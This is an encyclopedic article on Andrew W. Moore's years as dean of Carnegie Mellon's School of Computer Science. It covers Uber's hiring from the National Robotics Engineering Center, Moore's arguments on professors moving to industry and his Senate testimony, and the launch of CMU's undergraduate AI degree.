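# Andrew W. Moore as dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, 2014–2018

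## Moore's appointment and Uber's hiring from the robotics center, 2014–2016

Andrew W. Moore was dean of the School of Computer Science (SCS) at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh from August 2014 until late 2018. He specializes in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve by finding patterns in data. While he was dean, technology companies competed hard for experts in AI and robotics, many of whom worked in universities. Moore dealt with this competition as an administrator and argued about it in public. He also knew it from industry's side, since he came to the job from Google and returned there afterwards. Under him, the school brought its AI work together in a single initiative and opened the first undergraduate degree in AI in the United States.

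Moore received his doctorate from Cambridge in 1991 and joined the CMU faculty in 1993. His research group, the Auton Lab, worked on problems ranging from finding distant asteroids to detecting bioterrorism early from sales of over-the-counter medicines. In 2006 he became founding director of Google's engineering office in Pittsburgh, which the company put on CMU's campus to be near the university's engineers. The university's announcement, *Google VP Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science*, credits him with building that office up to hundreds of employees. He was a Google vice president when he succeeded Randal Bryant, who had been dean since 2004. The university's president, Subra Suresh, wanted closer ties with industry, and the announcement presented Moore's appointment as a step toward that.

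SCS is a college that had seven departments in 2017, including Machine Learning, Language Technologies and Robotics. The robotics department, known as the Robotics Institute, dates from 1979. Uber hired from one of its units, the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), which occupies a former foundry in Lawrenceville, a neighborhood away from the main campus.

### How NREC earns its money

NREC began in 1995 with $2.5 million of seed money from NASA, which also promised matching funds for projects with industry. According to Fourth Economy's *Robots in the Backyard* (2021), a history that CMU commissioned, public money made up most of the budget in the early 2000s, and company money grew quickly after 2005.

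Most university research is funded by government grants and aims at publication. SAE's *A new model for university research* (2011) reported that industry provided only 4.9% of academic research funding, and contrasted the usual model with NREC's, which starts from a sponsor's needs and aims at a robust working system. A client such as the Defense Department or the tractor maker John Deere pays for a project. NREC gives the client a quick proof of concept, then develops and tests the machine at length, and finishes with a prototype that someone can license or turn into a product.

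Under this arrangement the center's income depends on particular people. Each project has a principal investigator, the researcher who leads it and answers to the sponsor for it. NREC also had commercialization specialists, who helped develop the technology and showed prospective clients that it could become a product. The Verge, a technology news site, likened them to the partners in a law firm. When someone in either role leaves, the sponsor may not trust anyone else to finish the work, and the center can lose both the current contract and the person best placed to win the next one. Unlike a teaching department, which still has tuition income after a professor leaves, a contract center has little other income to fall back on.

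The effect of departures also depends on whether the people who leave come from one team or many. Herman Herman, who became NREC's director on 23 February 2015, told Motherboard in 2016 that a project of ten people can lose two and recover quickly, but one that loses 90 percent of its team is hard to continue.

### The hiring and the partnership

Uber, the San Francisco ride-hailing company, wanted cars that could drive themselves because its human drivers were its largest expense. CMU was an obvious place to look for people who could build them, because a CMU team had won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

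People began leaving NREC for Uber in January 2015. According to The Verge's *Uber gutted Carnegie Mellon's top robotics lab to build self-driving cars* (2015), a few software developers went first, then an entire team, and eventually the director, Anthony Stentz, who had been at the center since 1997. Uber had moved into a former chocolate factory that shared a parking lot with NREC, and most of the center's staff did not yet know Uber was there.

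On 2 February Uber and Carnegie Mellon announced a "strategic partnership". The statement from Carnegie Mellon University (2015) described a new Uber Advanced Technologies Center near the campus, joint research on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy, and Uber funding for faculty chairs and graduate fellowships. It did not mention Uber hiring NREC's staff. Moore welcomed the plan and looked forward to "working together on real-world applications". In the Associated Press's *Uber, Carnegie Mellon partnering on Pittsburgh research lab* (2015), he described CMU's efforts to build direct relationships with the top technology companies and added, "So it's not surprising that we tend to bump into each other."

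Rumors of the hiring were already circulating, and an unnamed source told the news site TechCrunch that Uber had "cleaned out" the Robotics Institute. Martial Hebert, the institute's director, called the need to reorganize a "slightly negative part" of the story but thought it much less important than the evidence that robotics had matured as an industry.

The Verge published the first detailed report on the affair in May. Six of the eight commercialization specialists listed on NREC's website had gone to Uber, and a seventh was Herman, the new director. Some who had left still came in part-time to finish old projects. One NREC insider complained that nobody could tell whether they were working for CMU or Uber, or what intellectual property they were taking with them. The partnership's launch event, which the February statement had promised within weeks, had not happened. CMU responded to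 The Verge's questions by referring it to Moore's February comments.

Around the start of June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the center was in crisis. One researcher told the *Journal* that Uber had offered some scientists hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Kell (2015) in *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet*. Moore, now less cheerful, told the *Journal* that the school had gone through "a tough period of three weeks" while it tried to work out how to go on with its research. He spoke of the difficulty in the past tense, but TribLIVE's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center* reported that CMU still stood to lose millions in federal money and was still "working to finalize" the February partnership. General Motors, a sponsor that had worked with CMU on autonomous driving since 2000, said the departures would not affect its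 agreement, because the agreement was with the university.

When Popular Science visited that spring, robots stood unattended in a lab that looked like a museum closed for renovations. By the time the magazine published *Uber Powerful* in September, NREC was filling vacancies, adding positions and looking for new contracts, and the article rejected the word "crisis".

On 9 September 2015, Uber gave CMU $5.5 million for one faculty chair and three fellowships in robotics (Walters, 2015, *Carnegie Mellon Receives $5.5M Gift from Uber for Professorship and Graduate Fellowships*). Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said it was "still early days in our partnership".

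Reuters reported in March 2016 that Uber and Carnegie Mellon had not collaborated on a single project, in a story that Fortune carried as *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). Uber's partnership with the University of Arizona, which began only in August 2015, already had research under way. Uber had hired nobody from the Arizona college and had given it no gift. Moore said of the lack of progress in Pittsburgh, "This is just something we haven't gotten around to." Herman called joint work with Uber "not a high priority".

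Reuters asked two people at CMU about the gift. Herman thought Uber had realized what its hiring had done and wanted to do right by the university. Raj Rajkumar, a professor in the College of Engineering who directed CMU's transportation center, thought Uber had good reason to stay on cordial terms with CMU because it was the best source of new employees. Both explanations could be true. Uber declined to answer Reuters's questions.

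### How many people left

Published counts of the departures range from 40 to more than 50, and estimates of NREC's size beforehand vary even more. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) gives both figures, 40 people out of 140.

| Source | People who left | Staff before |
|---|---|---|
| The Verge, May 2015 | about 50 | about 150 (50 was "about a third") |
| *The Wall Street Journal*, June 2015, as reported by Kell | 40: six principal investigators and 34 engineers | more than 100 engineers and scientists |
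| Popular Science, September 2015 | 40 or 50 | roughly 150 |
| Reuters, March 2016 | 40: four faculty and 36 researchers and technicians | no figure |
| The Economist, April 2016 | 40 | 140 |

The *Journal* and Reuters give the same total but divide it differently. They were probably sorting the same people by different criteria, since "faculty" describes an appointment and "principal investigator" describes a role on a project. NREC let people without a professor's title run projects. For example, Dimi Apostolopoulos, a senior systems scientist, headed one of its military projects in 2016. A count of project leaders could therefore easily be two higher than a count of faculty.

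The figure of 50 is harder to account for. It may come from a February TechCrunch report, which, as quoted by NBC Bay Area, said Uber was "hiring more than fifty senior scientists" from Carnegie Mellon as well as from NREC. That hiring was still in progress. Uber also recruited from Carnegie Robotics, a neighboring company whose founder, John Bares, a former NREC director, left to run Uber's new center. An outsider counting all the roboticists who had moved to Uber could have reached 50 without contradicting the university's count, which covered only its own losses from NREC.

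The better-supported count of employees who left for Uber is 40. CMU used that figure, and *The New York Times Magazine* wrote of "some 40 employees" in a passage reproduced in RealClearMarkets' *Uber Would Like to Buy the Robotics Department* (2015). That was 29 percent of the center's staff of 140. Some articles gave a larger share, 40 out of about 100, apparently because they compared everyone who left with only the engineers and scientists.

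NREC may have shrunk by more than 40 people. Fontaine wrote in *CMU robotics center rebuilding staff after 'Uber crisis'* in March 2016 that ten new hires had brought the workforce back to about 100, which implies a low point near 90. The *Journal* had reported that a few scientists moved to other Pittsburgh companies because they feared the center would close, which would account for part of the loss beyond 40.

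### The money

CMU told Reuters that NREC's projects had brought in an average of $27 million a year over fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The university projected $14 million for the fiscal year then under way, 48 percent below that average, and $17 million for the next. If both projections held, the two-year total would be $23 million less than at the earlier average.

Earlier reports point to a loss of similar size. Slashdot's *Carnegie Mellon Struggles After Uber Poaches Top Robotics Researchers*, a summary of the *Journal*'s article, reports that Herman gave a presentation on rebuilding the center in the spring of 2015. In it he expected contract funding to fall as low as $17 million in a year for which NREC had projected $30 million, again a gap of $13 million. That September, The Robot Report put the contracts left without senior staff to oversee them at $13 million, in addition to federal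 grants in the same position.

Moore described a smaller decline, telling Fontaine, also in March 2016, that contracts would total $17 million to $18 million in the current fiscal year, down from $25 million to $27 million before the departures. Reuters gave $17 million as the figure for the following year. One account may have assigned the figure to the wrong year, or the two may have counted contracts differently; neither article makes clear which. On Reuters's figures, revenue fell by almost half while staff fell by 29 percent, so the people Uber hired had brought in far more than their share. On Moore's figures, revenue fell by about a third, nearly in proportion to the loss of staff.

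On Reuters's figures, Uber's $5.5 million covers 42 percent of the first year's drop and 24 percent of the two-year shortfall. It is also less than one year's loss on the mildest reading of Moore's numbers, a fall from $25 million to $18 million. The money paid for a professorship and doctoral students and did not replace the working teams NREC had lost or the contracts that supported them.

The new federal projects helped more directly. Spice (2016), in *NREC Selected for Research Projects Totaling More Than $11 Million*, listed four: automated testing of critical software for the Defense Department ($4 million), a wheel that turns into a track while the vehicle is moving ($4.2 million), automation to let aircraft fly with smaller crews ($2.4 million) and robots that monitor sorghum bred for fuel ($1 million). They total $11.6 million over three years, compared with the $81 million NREC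 would have taken in at its old average. That is a little under $4 million a year, less than a third of the annual drop. A center of this kind has to keep winning contracts just to maintain its income, so the four awards were more a sign that sponsors still trusted it than a replacement for the lost income.

### Moore's view a year later

"A year later, I'm very happy how this all ended out," Moore told Reuters. He spoke to Fontaine of the "Uber crisis" and said that NREC was back on a "growth pathway". He acknowledged in the university's announcement of the new projects that CMU had no research partnership with Uber, and called the company "a great addition to Pittsburgh".

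His main evidence concerned the school as a whole. Four faculty members were on leave at Uber, which meant they could work there for an agreed period and keep the right to return. SCS had hired four new faculty in robotics and 13 in machine learning, systems and algorithms. The Robotics Institute had a record 410 students and had enlarged its master's programs by over a third. Hiring 17 professors with four on leave is a good year for a dean, but most of the people Uber took were engineers and technicians at NREC, which had made ten technical hires in six months.

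Some of the research also stopped. Fontaine's article, which drew on Moore, reported that the exodus had not forced NREC to abandon any of it. Later in 2016, Herman told Motherboard that the center had cancelled two projects after delivering what it owed on them. Both statements can be true if "abandon" means breaking a promise to a sponsor, but a reader of Fontaine's article would not have guessed that two projects had ended.

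Moore's satisfaction had some support among his colleagues. Claire Le Goues, a computer scientist at CMU, objected to the *Times Magazine* account in a blog post, *Industry vs. Academia, or, the Grey Lady Misses the Point* (2015). Le Goues wrote that the scale of the hiring had surprised everyone, but that NREC's staff had already been considering moves to the private sector and an Uber laboratory was mostly good for Pittsburgh. One of the post's examples was Moore, who had left CMU for Google and then built a large Google office in the city. Le Goues worried more about students, who could earn far more from a company internship than from a summer of research and so might never find out whether research suited them. Moore soon argued more generally that moves between universities and companies benefit universities.

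NREC recovered. In the 2016 interview, Herman put its staff at about 115 and doubted that a forced partnership with Uber would have gone any better. Uber was by then testing its self-driving cars on Pittsburgh's streets. By fiscal 2020, according to Fourth Economy, the center's revenue and employment had reached record highs, with a staff of more than 160.

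## Moore's public argument about professors leaving for industry, 2015–2018

Moore's answers to questions about Uber grew into a general argument about academic careers. In October 2015 he described an "incredible shortage" of people trained in the mathematics, statistics and computer science needed to build AI systems, as Reese (2015) reported in *A Powerful Look at the Future of AI*. Universities employed many of the people with this training, so companies recruited there. Moore defended these departures in an August 2016 article, but he also expressed concern about them to The Economist that April and to the US Senate that November.

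### The case for letting professors go

Moore made his case in *It's not 'corporate poaching'*, published on 3 August 2016 by The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. He took the loss of 40 employees to Uber seriously, but he objected to the word "poaching" and wrote instead of a "free market for brilliant people".

Moore thought no university could hire people in a field that changes as fast as computer science or robotics and expect to keep them for three or four decades. Five to 15 SCS faculty members took leaves of absence each year to work in industry. Some never returned, but many did, and Moore gave himself as an example. He expected many academics to spend five or ten years teaching and doing research, a few years at a start-up or a technology company, and then another five or ten years at a university.

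People often asked Moore how a university could compete with industry pay. He answered that money motivates researchers less than most people think and they care more about changing the world. At a university they can develop disruptive ideas, and at a company they can bring the technology to millions of people, so an ambitious researcher might well want both.

Moore also thought the public gained when professors moved to industry. He argued that the federal government pays for academic research and local governments support universities, so both should expect a return, and that researchers who join companies bring their knowledge into the economy. He said departures also make room for new people and ideas. He wrote that SCS was hiring 27 faculty members in robotics and computer science in the year the four professors left for Uber.

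Moore still wanted to keep good people and proposed two ways to do it. The first was to reduce bureaucratic obstacles, the most common complaint among those who left, and the school was trying to do this. The second required federal money. Moore wrote that Japan and Europe had retained talent by giving the best researchers, whatever their institution, large grants with few conditions. The Pentagon had once funded CMU and a handful of other institutions in a similar way, and Moore credited that approach with early work on operating systems, shared file servers, speech recognition and a self-driving vehicle.

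Other people in the field also named attractions besides pay. The Economist reported that academics liked seeing their ideas reach the market quickly and that a company job could free them from the uncertainty of winning grants. Andrew Ng, who had taught at Stanford before leading AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, cited computing power and large data sets. These accounts don't measure how much pay matters, but they suggest a limit to Moore's remedies. Even a grant generous enough to buy computers and relieve the worry about funding cannot give a professor access to a company's data.

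### The article and the facts of the time

The article is weakest on money. Moore conceded that a university can lose the grants and contracts that supported the people who leave, but he called this "largely a wash" because the university also stops paying their salaries. That is true only of the part of a grant that pays salaries. Grants usually also include overhead, a percentage for buildings and administration, and those costs remain after the researcher leaves. The university projected that NREC's annual revenue would fall by $13 million after 40 people left, or $325,000 per person. To break even, the center would have had to save that much each year for every departure. It saved on hardware as well as salaries, since contracts paid for both, but probably not that much.

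Moore said finances worried him less than the school's obligations to its sponsors. He wrote that colleagues had taken over the work of those who left NREC and that "nothing was dropped". His example was CMU's rescue robot, which took part in a DARPA competition as planned. NREC did cancel two projects, so his claim can only be true of the work it owed its sponsors. Finishing other people's projects also takes time that engineers could have spent on new ones.

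In 2015 Higher Ed Dive, a news site about universities, judged NREC's loss of knowledge more serious than its loss of money and expected the effects to last for years. It also suggested that prospective robotics students might hesitate to choose CMU. Moore's optimism was better founded on that point, since the Robotics Institute had a record number of students a year later.

Moore's figures for new hires are inconsistent. In March 2016, Reuters reported 17, four of them in robotics. StrictlyVC's *It's Not Just Uber* (2016), an interview from late April, also has Moore giving 17 for the past year, but with about half in robotics. By August the number was 27. The two totals may cover different twelve-month periods, or the larger may include more kinds of faculty. Both exceed 15, the most faculty who usually went on leave in a year, so the school was probably growing. It is less certain that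 robotics was growing, because four hires would only have matched the four professors who went to Uber, while half of 17 would have been about twice that number.

In the same interview Moore complained that the public perception of a mass departure was "what really hurts", since only four of "about 40 faculty" had gone to Uber. He must have meant the roboticists or some other part of the school, because he told an interviewer in 2017 that SCS had 250 faculty (High 2017, *Andrew Moore, Dean of the School of Computer Science*). Four is under 2 percent of the whole school but a tenth of a group of 40, which is a lot for one department to lose to one company at once.

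Even 27 professors could not have replaced NREC's engineers, because new professors usually have their own research plans and need years to build a group of students. Moore's figures on leaves of absence cover only faculty, so they don't show how many of the engineers might return.

### The seed-corn problem

In April 2016, the same month as the interview about poaching, Moore expressed the opposite worry to The Economist. He feared a "seed corn" problem, named for the part of a harvest that farmers must save to plant the next year's crop. If companies hire too many professors, universities may have too few left to train new researchers, and the companies will eventually run short of researchers too.

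The magazine added that research would suffer if fewer people shared their ideas openly or worked on projects that take decades. But it said the harm might never come, because the money in AI was attracting new students, and companies could afford to endow professorships and pay for more research grants, as Uber had done on a small scale at CMU. There were no reliable statistics on how many academics were joining companies, so nobody could tell how close universities were to running short of faculty.

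### The Senate testimony

On 30 November 2016 Moore testified before a Senate subcommittee on science and competitiveness. It was the first congressional hearing to deal only with AI, according to *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, reported that Moore told the senators the "talent war" kept him awake at night. He also thought the United States was training experts too slowly. "We're so short of experts here," he said, according to CIO Dive, and he added that China and India were producing many capable scientists.

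In *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2016), Moore estimated that a computer science graduate with expert training in AI adds $5 million to $10 million to a company's profit. He based this on his experience at a leading technology company, but showed no calculation and did not say whether he meant a year's work or a whole career. The figure may not hold for less profitable employers. If it was even roughly right, a company could pay an expert many times a professor's salary and still make money.

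Moore thought such experts were rare because they needed a natural ability for logic, mathematics and very large software systems, and then had to complete training in many subjects at once, from algorithms and robotics to ethics and advanced probability. Professors trained thousands of them every year. He said professors were leaving universities because doing so had become more lucrative and because money for university research had become harder to raise. If many professors left and graduate schools failed to replace them, he warned, the country's supply of experts would dry up.

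As an example, Moore told the senators that some of his colleagues were struggling to find money for research on better prosthetic hands, while industry was offering "start-up packages" of two to three million dollars (The Register, *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*, 2016). In universities, that term usually means a budget for setting up a laboratory. If Moore meant that, companies were outbidding universities on research money as well as pay.

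His emphasis had changed since August, when he wrote that pay was secondary and that funding "has never been higher". The funding remark was about CMU, and a leading school can do well while researchers elsewhere struggle. His two positions on pay are also compatible if researchers will give up some income for work they like but not several times their salary, though Moore did not draw that distinction.

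Moore's main proposal for keeping professors was "star grants", multi-year awards to the top 100 researchers, modeled on what some competing countries did. He did not say what the program would cost. He also told the senators that well over 100 faculty at Carnegie Mellon alone worked on AI, so the program would have reached fewer people than one university employed in the field. It might have kept the most famous researchers, whom companies were bidding hardest for, but it would have done little for the many other professors who train students.

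Moore suggested more graduate fellowships in AI-related fields and longer research awards that would let a professor support a student through an entire degree. He also favored an open network of data and knowledge, arguing that keeping data private was holding back academic research. The network proposal came closer than the August article to addressing one of the attractions Ng had named.

Moore also wanted more children to learn computing. He called for research universities to work with schools and community colleges, and cited a project in Pittsburgh's public schools in which volunteer computer scientists helped teachers through Microsoft's TEALS program. He asked that the country keep attracting talented people from abroad, and he was still concerned about immigration in 2018.

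Accounts differ on how many pupils Moore wanted to train and how old they should be. The written statement gives no number. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents academic and industrial computer scientists, published *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* on the day of the hearing. It quotes Moore as wanting to train "a million of the nation's high schoolers". The university's own release, by Spice (2016), *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors*, also gives the figure as one million high school students. But according to Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education*, he spoke of a million middle school children, of whom perhaps 1 percent would stay with AI.

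The high school version is better supported, because it appears in a direct quotation and in the university's release. But CRA reports that Moore also mentioned middle school at the hearing. When Senator John Thune asked how to win the talent war, Moore answered that it began in middle school, with more pupils learning mathematics and science. Engadget may have combined the two remarks, or Moore may have repeated the number in his reply. He can hardly have expected all million students to become experts, because CIO Dive estimated that American universities were producing only about 50,000 computer science graduates a year. If 1 percent of the million stayed with the subject, that would be 10,000 people.

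### Whether the two sides fit together

Moore had already raised the seed-corn problem in April, so he did not simply change his mind between the August article and the November hearing. He also combined both views on the day of the hearing. Spice quotes him as worried that the training of young experts would stall because so many professors were moving into industry, and reports that he recommended federal research strategies to encourage professors to move back and forth throughout their careers.

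The two sides can be reconciled if circulation does good when enough people return or the university can replace them, and does harm otherwise. Moore never said how many losses would be too many, but judging by his numbers, SCS seems to have stayed below that level. Five to 15 leaves a year from a faculty of 250 is 2 to 6 percent. Even if nobody had returned, 17 new hires would have covered the departures to industry in the worst year, though retirements and moves to other universities would have added to the losses. According to High, by October 2017 the school was hiring at higher rates because it expected the departures to continue.

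Moore offered much less evidence that people returned. "Some never come back. Most do," he told StrictlyVC, adding that leaves lasted one, two or up to four years. In August he said "many" instead of "most". He gave no count of returns for any year. He himself returned eight years after leaving for Google, and as dean, so he is a poor example of a professor returning from an ordinary leave. In the testimony he described the CMU faculty in leading positions at the big AI companies as "typically on leave", which does not show that they would return.

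The hiring figures also come from a single school, which Moore described to the senators as the best in the country for computer science. Such a school can fill its vacancies by recruiting from other universities, but each hire creates a vacancy elsewhere. It could therefore keep replacing its losses long after weaker departments no longer could. Moore could reasonably be confident about SCS and worried about the country. But in the August article he also called the competition with industry great for academia in general, and his only evidence for that came from CMU.

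His audiences may also have affected what he stressed. After the Uber affair, a dean had good reason to reassure sponsors and job applicants. At the Senate he was asking for research money, and he also sat on the CRA's government affairs committee.

### Students and the city

In the blog post of September 2015, Le Goues objected that *The New York Times Magazine* had treated an exceptional event as a trend. Le Goues wrote that individual professors leaving for industry "isn't really the problem" and gave figures to show how industry attracts students. An undergraduate could earn $15 an hour on a summer research project ($7,200 for twelve full-time weeks) or $20,000 as an intern at Facebook. The internship could also lead to a job offer of more than $100,000 straight after a bachelor's degree, while a student with no research experience would have a weak application to graduate school.

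Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, told The Economist that companies were also trying to hire his graduate students before they finished their degrees.

If Le Goues was right, a school could replace every professor who left and still produce fewer researchers, so counting professors misses much of the seed-corn problem. In the post, Le Goues gave no figures on how many students gave up research and presented the point as one person's view. Le Goues also noted that computer science had more graduate students who wanted to be professors than jobs for them, which suggests that the shortage had not yet reached the academic job market as a whole. Moore's fellowships would have helped students who had already chosen graduate school, but not undergraduates deciding between research and a job at Facebook.

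Le Goues and Moore agreed that Pittsburgh had benefited. Le Goues wrote that, over 20 or 30 years, publicly funded research in robotics and machine learning had led to company laboratories in a city that could have collapsed with the steel industry. Pittsburgh had property to spare and good relations between the city, its universities and its technology companies, so it could absorb a laboratory like Uber's more easily than Silicon Valley could. Le Goues wanted the press to credit the National Science Foundation, NASA and DARPA, the federal agencies that had paid for the kind of early research that companies increasingly did not fund.

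## The CMU AI initiative and the undergraduate AI degree, 2017–2018

The experts Moore described to the Senate as scarce had to know several fields at once. Most students and researchers specialize in one part of AI, such as machine learning or computer vision, but a product like Apple's voice assistant Siri needs many parts to work together. "We have done a good job of covering all the component parts," Moore told Vanian (2017) in *Carnegie Mellon's AI Program Aims to Better Prepare Students for the Changing Workforce*. He thought computer scientists now had to work on "the science of putting it all together".

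Vanian compared the task to building a skyscraper, which takes both structural engineers and people who can mix concrete. SCS had specialists of every kind, but they worked in separate departments. Moore responded with CMU AI, an initiative to coordinate the school's AI research and teaching, and then with a bachelor's degree in AI.

### The AI stack

Moore had already arranged the parts of AI as a "stack" in his written testimony of November 2016, with each layer building on those below it. A self-driving car approaching a cyclist shows how the layers connect.

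The bottom layer is hardware, the processors and storage, such as the on-board computers in a car. Moore put the "data science kernel" above the hardware. This is the software that handles very large amounts of data, which in a car means a constant stream of readings from cameras and other sensors. The machine-learning layer finds patterns in the data, so the car can identify a patch of a camera image as a cyclist.

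The modeling layer uses statistics to predict how things in the real world will behave. It might estimate where a cyclist will be in two seconds and how likely the cyclist is to swerve around a parked van. The decision-support layer then assembles the facts and weighs possible actions, such as braking or changing lanes. Moore used autonomous vehicles as an example of this layer because they have to react quickly to changing traffic.

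The top layer contains two kinds of application. Autonomous systems act by themselves, as a car must when it has half a second to react to a collision. Other systems augment human abilities. A car of this kind would use the same lower layers to warn the driver. Moore's examples included robot arms controlled by people with spinal injuries, and a project led by Rita Singh at CMU that profiled people from their voices. Singh's team analyzed hoax Mayday calls for Coast Guard investigators and described the callers, their locations and their equipment.

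The half-second limit also shows why developing the layers separately is risky. A vision specialist might make the car's recognition program more accurate with a slower method, but the car would be less safe if the answer came too late to brake. Mistakes also carry upward, so if the machine-learning layer misses the cyclist, good planning in the layers above won't prevent a crash.

### What CMU AI added

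Moore launched CMU AI on 27 June 2017. Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Solidifies Leadership Role in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that it had more than 100 faculty in the school's seven departments and nearly 1,000 students. Moore directed it with four colleagues: Jaime Carbonell, head of the Language Technologies Institute; Martial Hebert, head of the Robotics Institute; Manuela Veloso, head of the Machine Learning Department; and Tuomas Sandholm, a computer science professor. Because three of the directors headed departments, the group was well placed to coordinate teaching.

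Most of what the initiative covered already existed. Seven months earlier, Moore had told the Senate that well over 100 faculty and 1,000 students at Carnegie Mellon worked on AI. The launch announcement contained no budget, no new faculty posts and no new courses. Its examples of CMU's achievements included champion robot soccer players, components of IBM's quiz-playing Watson system and a program that had beaten four top poker players. All of them predated CMU AI, so the school's researchers had built complete systems without it. The case for change was stronger in teaching, which was the main subject of Moore's complaint to Vanian.

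The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *CMU receives $1M gift to support machine learning research for 'social good'* reported in August 2017 that the university had created CMU AI partly to attract investors and funding. After the initiative began, Uptake, a Chicago company that sells predictive software, gave $1 million to create a fund for student and faculty projects with nonprofits and government agencies. The gift was less than a fifth of what Uber had given for its professorship and fellowships. Roni Rosenfeld, a professor already doing influenza research for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, led the fund.

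The reported number of faculty in CMU AI roughly doubled within 14 months as the count expanded beyond SCS. The first count was of more than 100 faculty in SCS. By May 2018 the university reported almost 200 people, in areas "that range from art to public policy". When Moore announced that he was leaving, the figure was more than 200 "from across campus", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Moore Steps Down as Dean of CMU's School of Computer Science*. By Moore's figures, the school hired 17 to 27 professors in a good year, far too few to account for the increase.

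The degree was a more substantial addition, although the idea was older than the initiative. Reid Simmons, who became the degree's director, said the school had been considering an AI degree for about four years and began serious work in the fall of 2017 (High (2018), in *Carnegie Mellon Establishes The First Undergrad Degree In AI*). The discussions began around the time of Moore's appointment, and the serious work a few months after the launch of CMU AI. The initiative may have helped, but Simmons gave student demand as the main reason for the degree.

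### The AI major

CMU announced the Bachelor of Science in Artificial Intelligence on 10 May 2018, to begin that fall. According to *Carnegie Mellon Launches Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence* (Spice, 2018), students first had to be admitted to SCS and spend a year on introductory courses. They could then choose AI, computer science or computational biology, a major that had begun the year before. The school limited the AI program to 100 second-, third- and fourth-year students, or about 30 to 35 new ones a year. SCS then had about 735 undergraduates. For the first fall, a few second- and third-year students who had already taken enough relevant courses could apply to transfer.

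Simmons, a research professor of robotics and computer science, was finishing two and a half years at the National Science Foundation when CMU announced the degree. In EdScoop's *What the country's first undergrad program in artificial intelligence will look like*, he said the university already had nearly two dozen courses in AI and related fields. Students could take some of them as part of another degree, minor in machine learning or add a second major in robotics, but there was no full AI curriculum. The new degree therefore largely organized courses that CMU already taught.

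Like computer science majors, AI majors learned the fundamentals of mathematics and computer science, including programming, algorithms and computer systems. They then took further courses in statistics and probability, computational modeling, machine learning and symbolic computation, in which programs work with explicit symbols and rules. Computer science majors learned general methods for a wide variety of tasks, while AI majors concentrated on using complicated inputs, such as images, language and huge databases, to make decisions or extend human abilities.

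Simmons gave a fuller list of subjects in The Next Web's *Carnegie Mellon becomes first US university to offer undergraduate degree in AI* (2018), including search and planning, graphical models (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another), robotics, computer vision, language understanding and human-AI interaction. These subjects covered the upper layers of Moore's stack well, and the shared computer science courses covered the lower ones. But most of the subjects were individual components. Robotics came closest to the science of putting everything together, since a robot has to perceive, plan and act. Students could also practice joining the parts in research projects.

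CMU's claim to be first in the United States was accurate only in that it was the first to make AI a separate undergraduate major. The Associated Press (2018) reported that many American universities already offered AI as a track within computer science or computer engineering. European institutions already had AI programs, according to EdScoop.

CMU had awarded a bachelor's degree in AI in 1988 to Jared Leinbach, who designed the major from courses in computer science, cognitive psychology, linguistics and philosophy, with a couple of classes at the University of Pittsburgh. Leinbach had to persuade professors in all these disciplines to approve the plan. In 2018, students could enroll in a program the university had designed.

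### Safety, trust and ethics

In the same testimony, Moore told the senators that the country needed "a science of safety, dependability, and trust for AI systems". The traditional way to verify software is to check it against a specification. Moore said this did not fully work for systems that learn and keep improving, and he asked for money for new methods and places to test them. He also wanted computer scientists to work with social scientists and legal experts on privacy and ethics. CMU was starting an initiative on these subjects with a gift from the law firm K&L Gates.

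The degree covered the ethical part of this program. AI majors had to take an ethics course, according to the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *CMU's Reid Simmons to head first AI major at a U.S. university*. Simmons also planned to encourage professors to include ethics in their technical courses, so the amount would depend on who taught them. A machine-learning course might include a section on fairness and bias, for example, and a computer vision course might assign projects with a public benefit. CMU also promised independent study on uses of AI in transportation, health care and education, and planned to bring in faculty from its humanities, public policy and engineering colleges.

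Moore's request for a science of safety had less influence on the curriculum. Neither the university's announcement nor Simmons's list of subjects included verification or safety testing. Human-AI interaction was the nearest subject, since Moore had also asked for research on systems that pass work between a person and a machine or help an overloaded operator. Students could learn in the ethics course why an unfair or dangerous system is wrong, but would not necessarily learn how to show that a system is safe.

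CMU has since extended some ethics teaching beyond AI majors. All first-year students in the school now receive an introduction to computational ethics, according to the university's admissions page *School of Computer Science*.

### Results of the degree

The first cohort had 18 students, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Spice (2020) reported in *CMU's AI Undergraduate Program Will Confer Its First Degrees* that the program had 96 students by May 2020, close to its limit. The university was building a 2,000-square-foot workshop where students could use robots, drones and powerful computers for their projects.

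Two students graduated that month. Shashank Ojha went to Nuro, which makes self-driving delivery vehicles, and said he probably would not have had the skills for the job without his robotics courses. Alexander Litzenberger founded Agot.ai, which used computer vision to follow restaurant orders and add up the bill. Both went into the kind of work Moore had in mind, where several parts of AI must operate together. But they had entered CMU before the degree existed, and two graduates are too few to show what the degree added to their prospects.

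SCS awarded 281 bachelor's degrees in the 2023–24 academic year, 218 of them in computer science (Carnegie Mellon University's *Degrees Granted Academic Year 2023-24*). The table doesn't list AI separately. The AI degrees are probably among the 46 listed as "SCS Interdisciplinary", because several departments teach the major and the school has no AI department. If most of the 46 are AI degrees, the program has probably grown a little beyond its original intake of 30 to 35 a year, though it remains far smaller than computer science.

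Six months after graduation, 97 percent of the AI majors in the class of 2023 had a job or a place in graduate school, and their average salary was $147,250, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Carnegie Mellon's admissions page for the program. The School of Computer Science as a whole had the same placement rate for the class of 2025, with an average salary of $156,396. The salaries are from different years, so they don't establish which degree pays better. The equal placement rates suggest that AI majors did well largely because they were graduates of the school.

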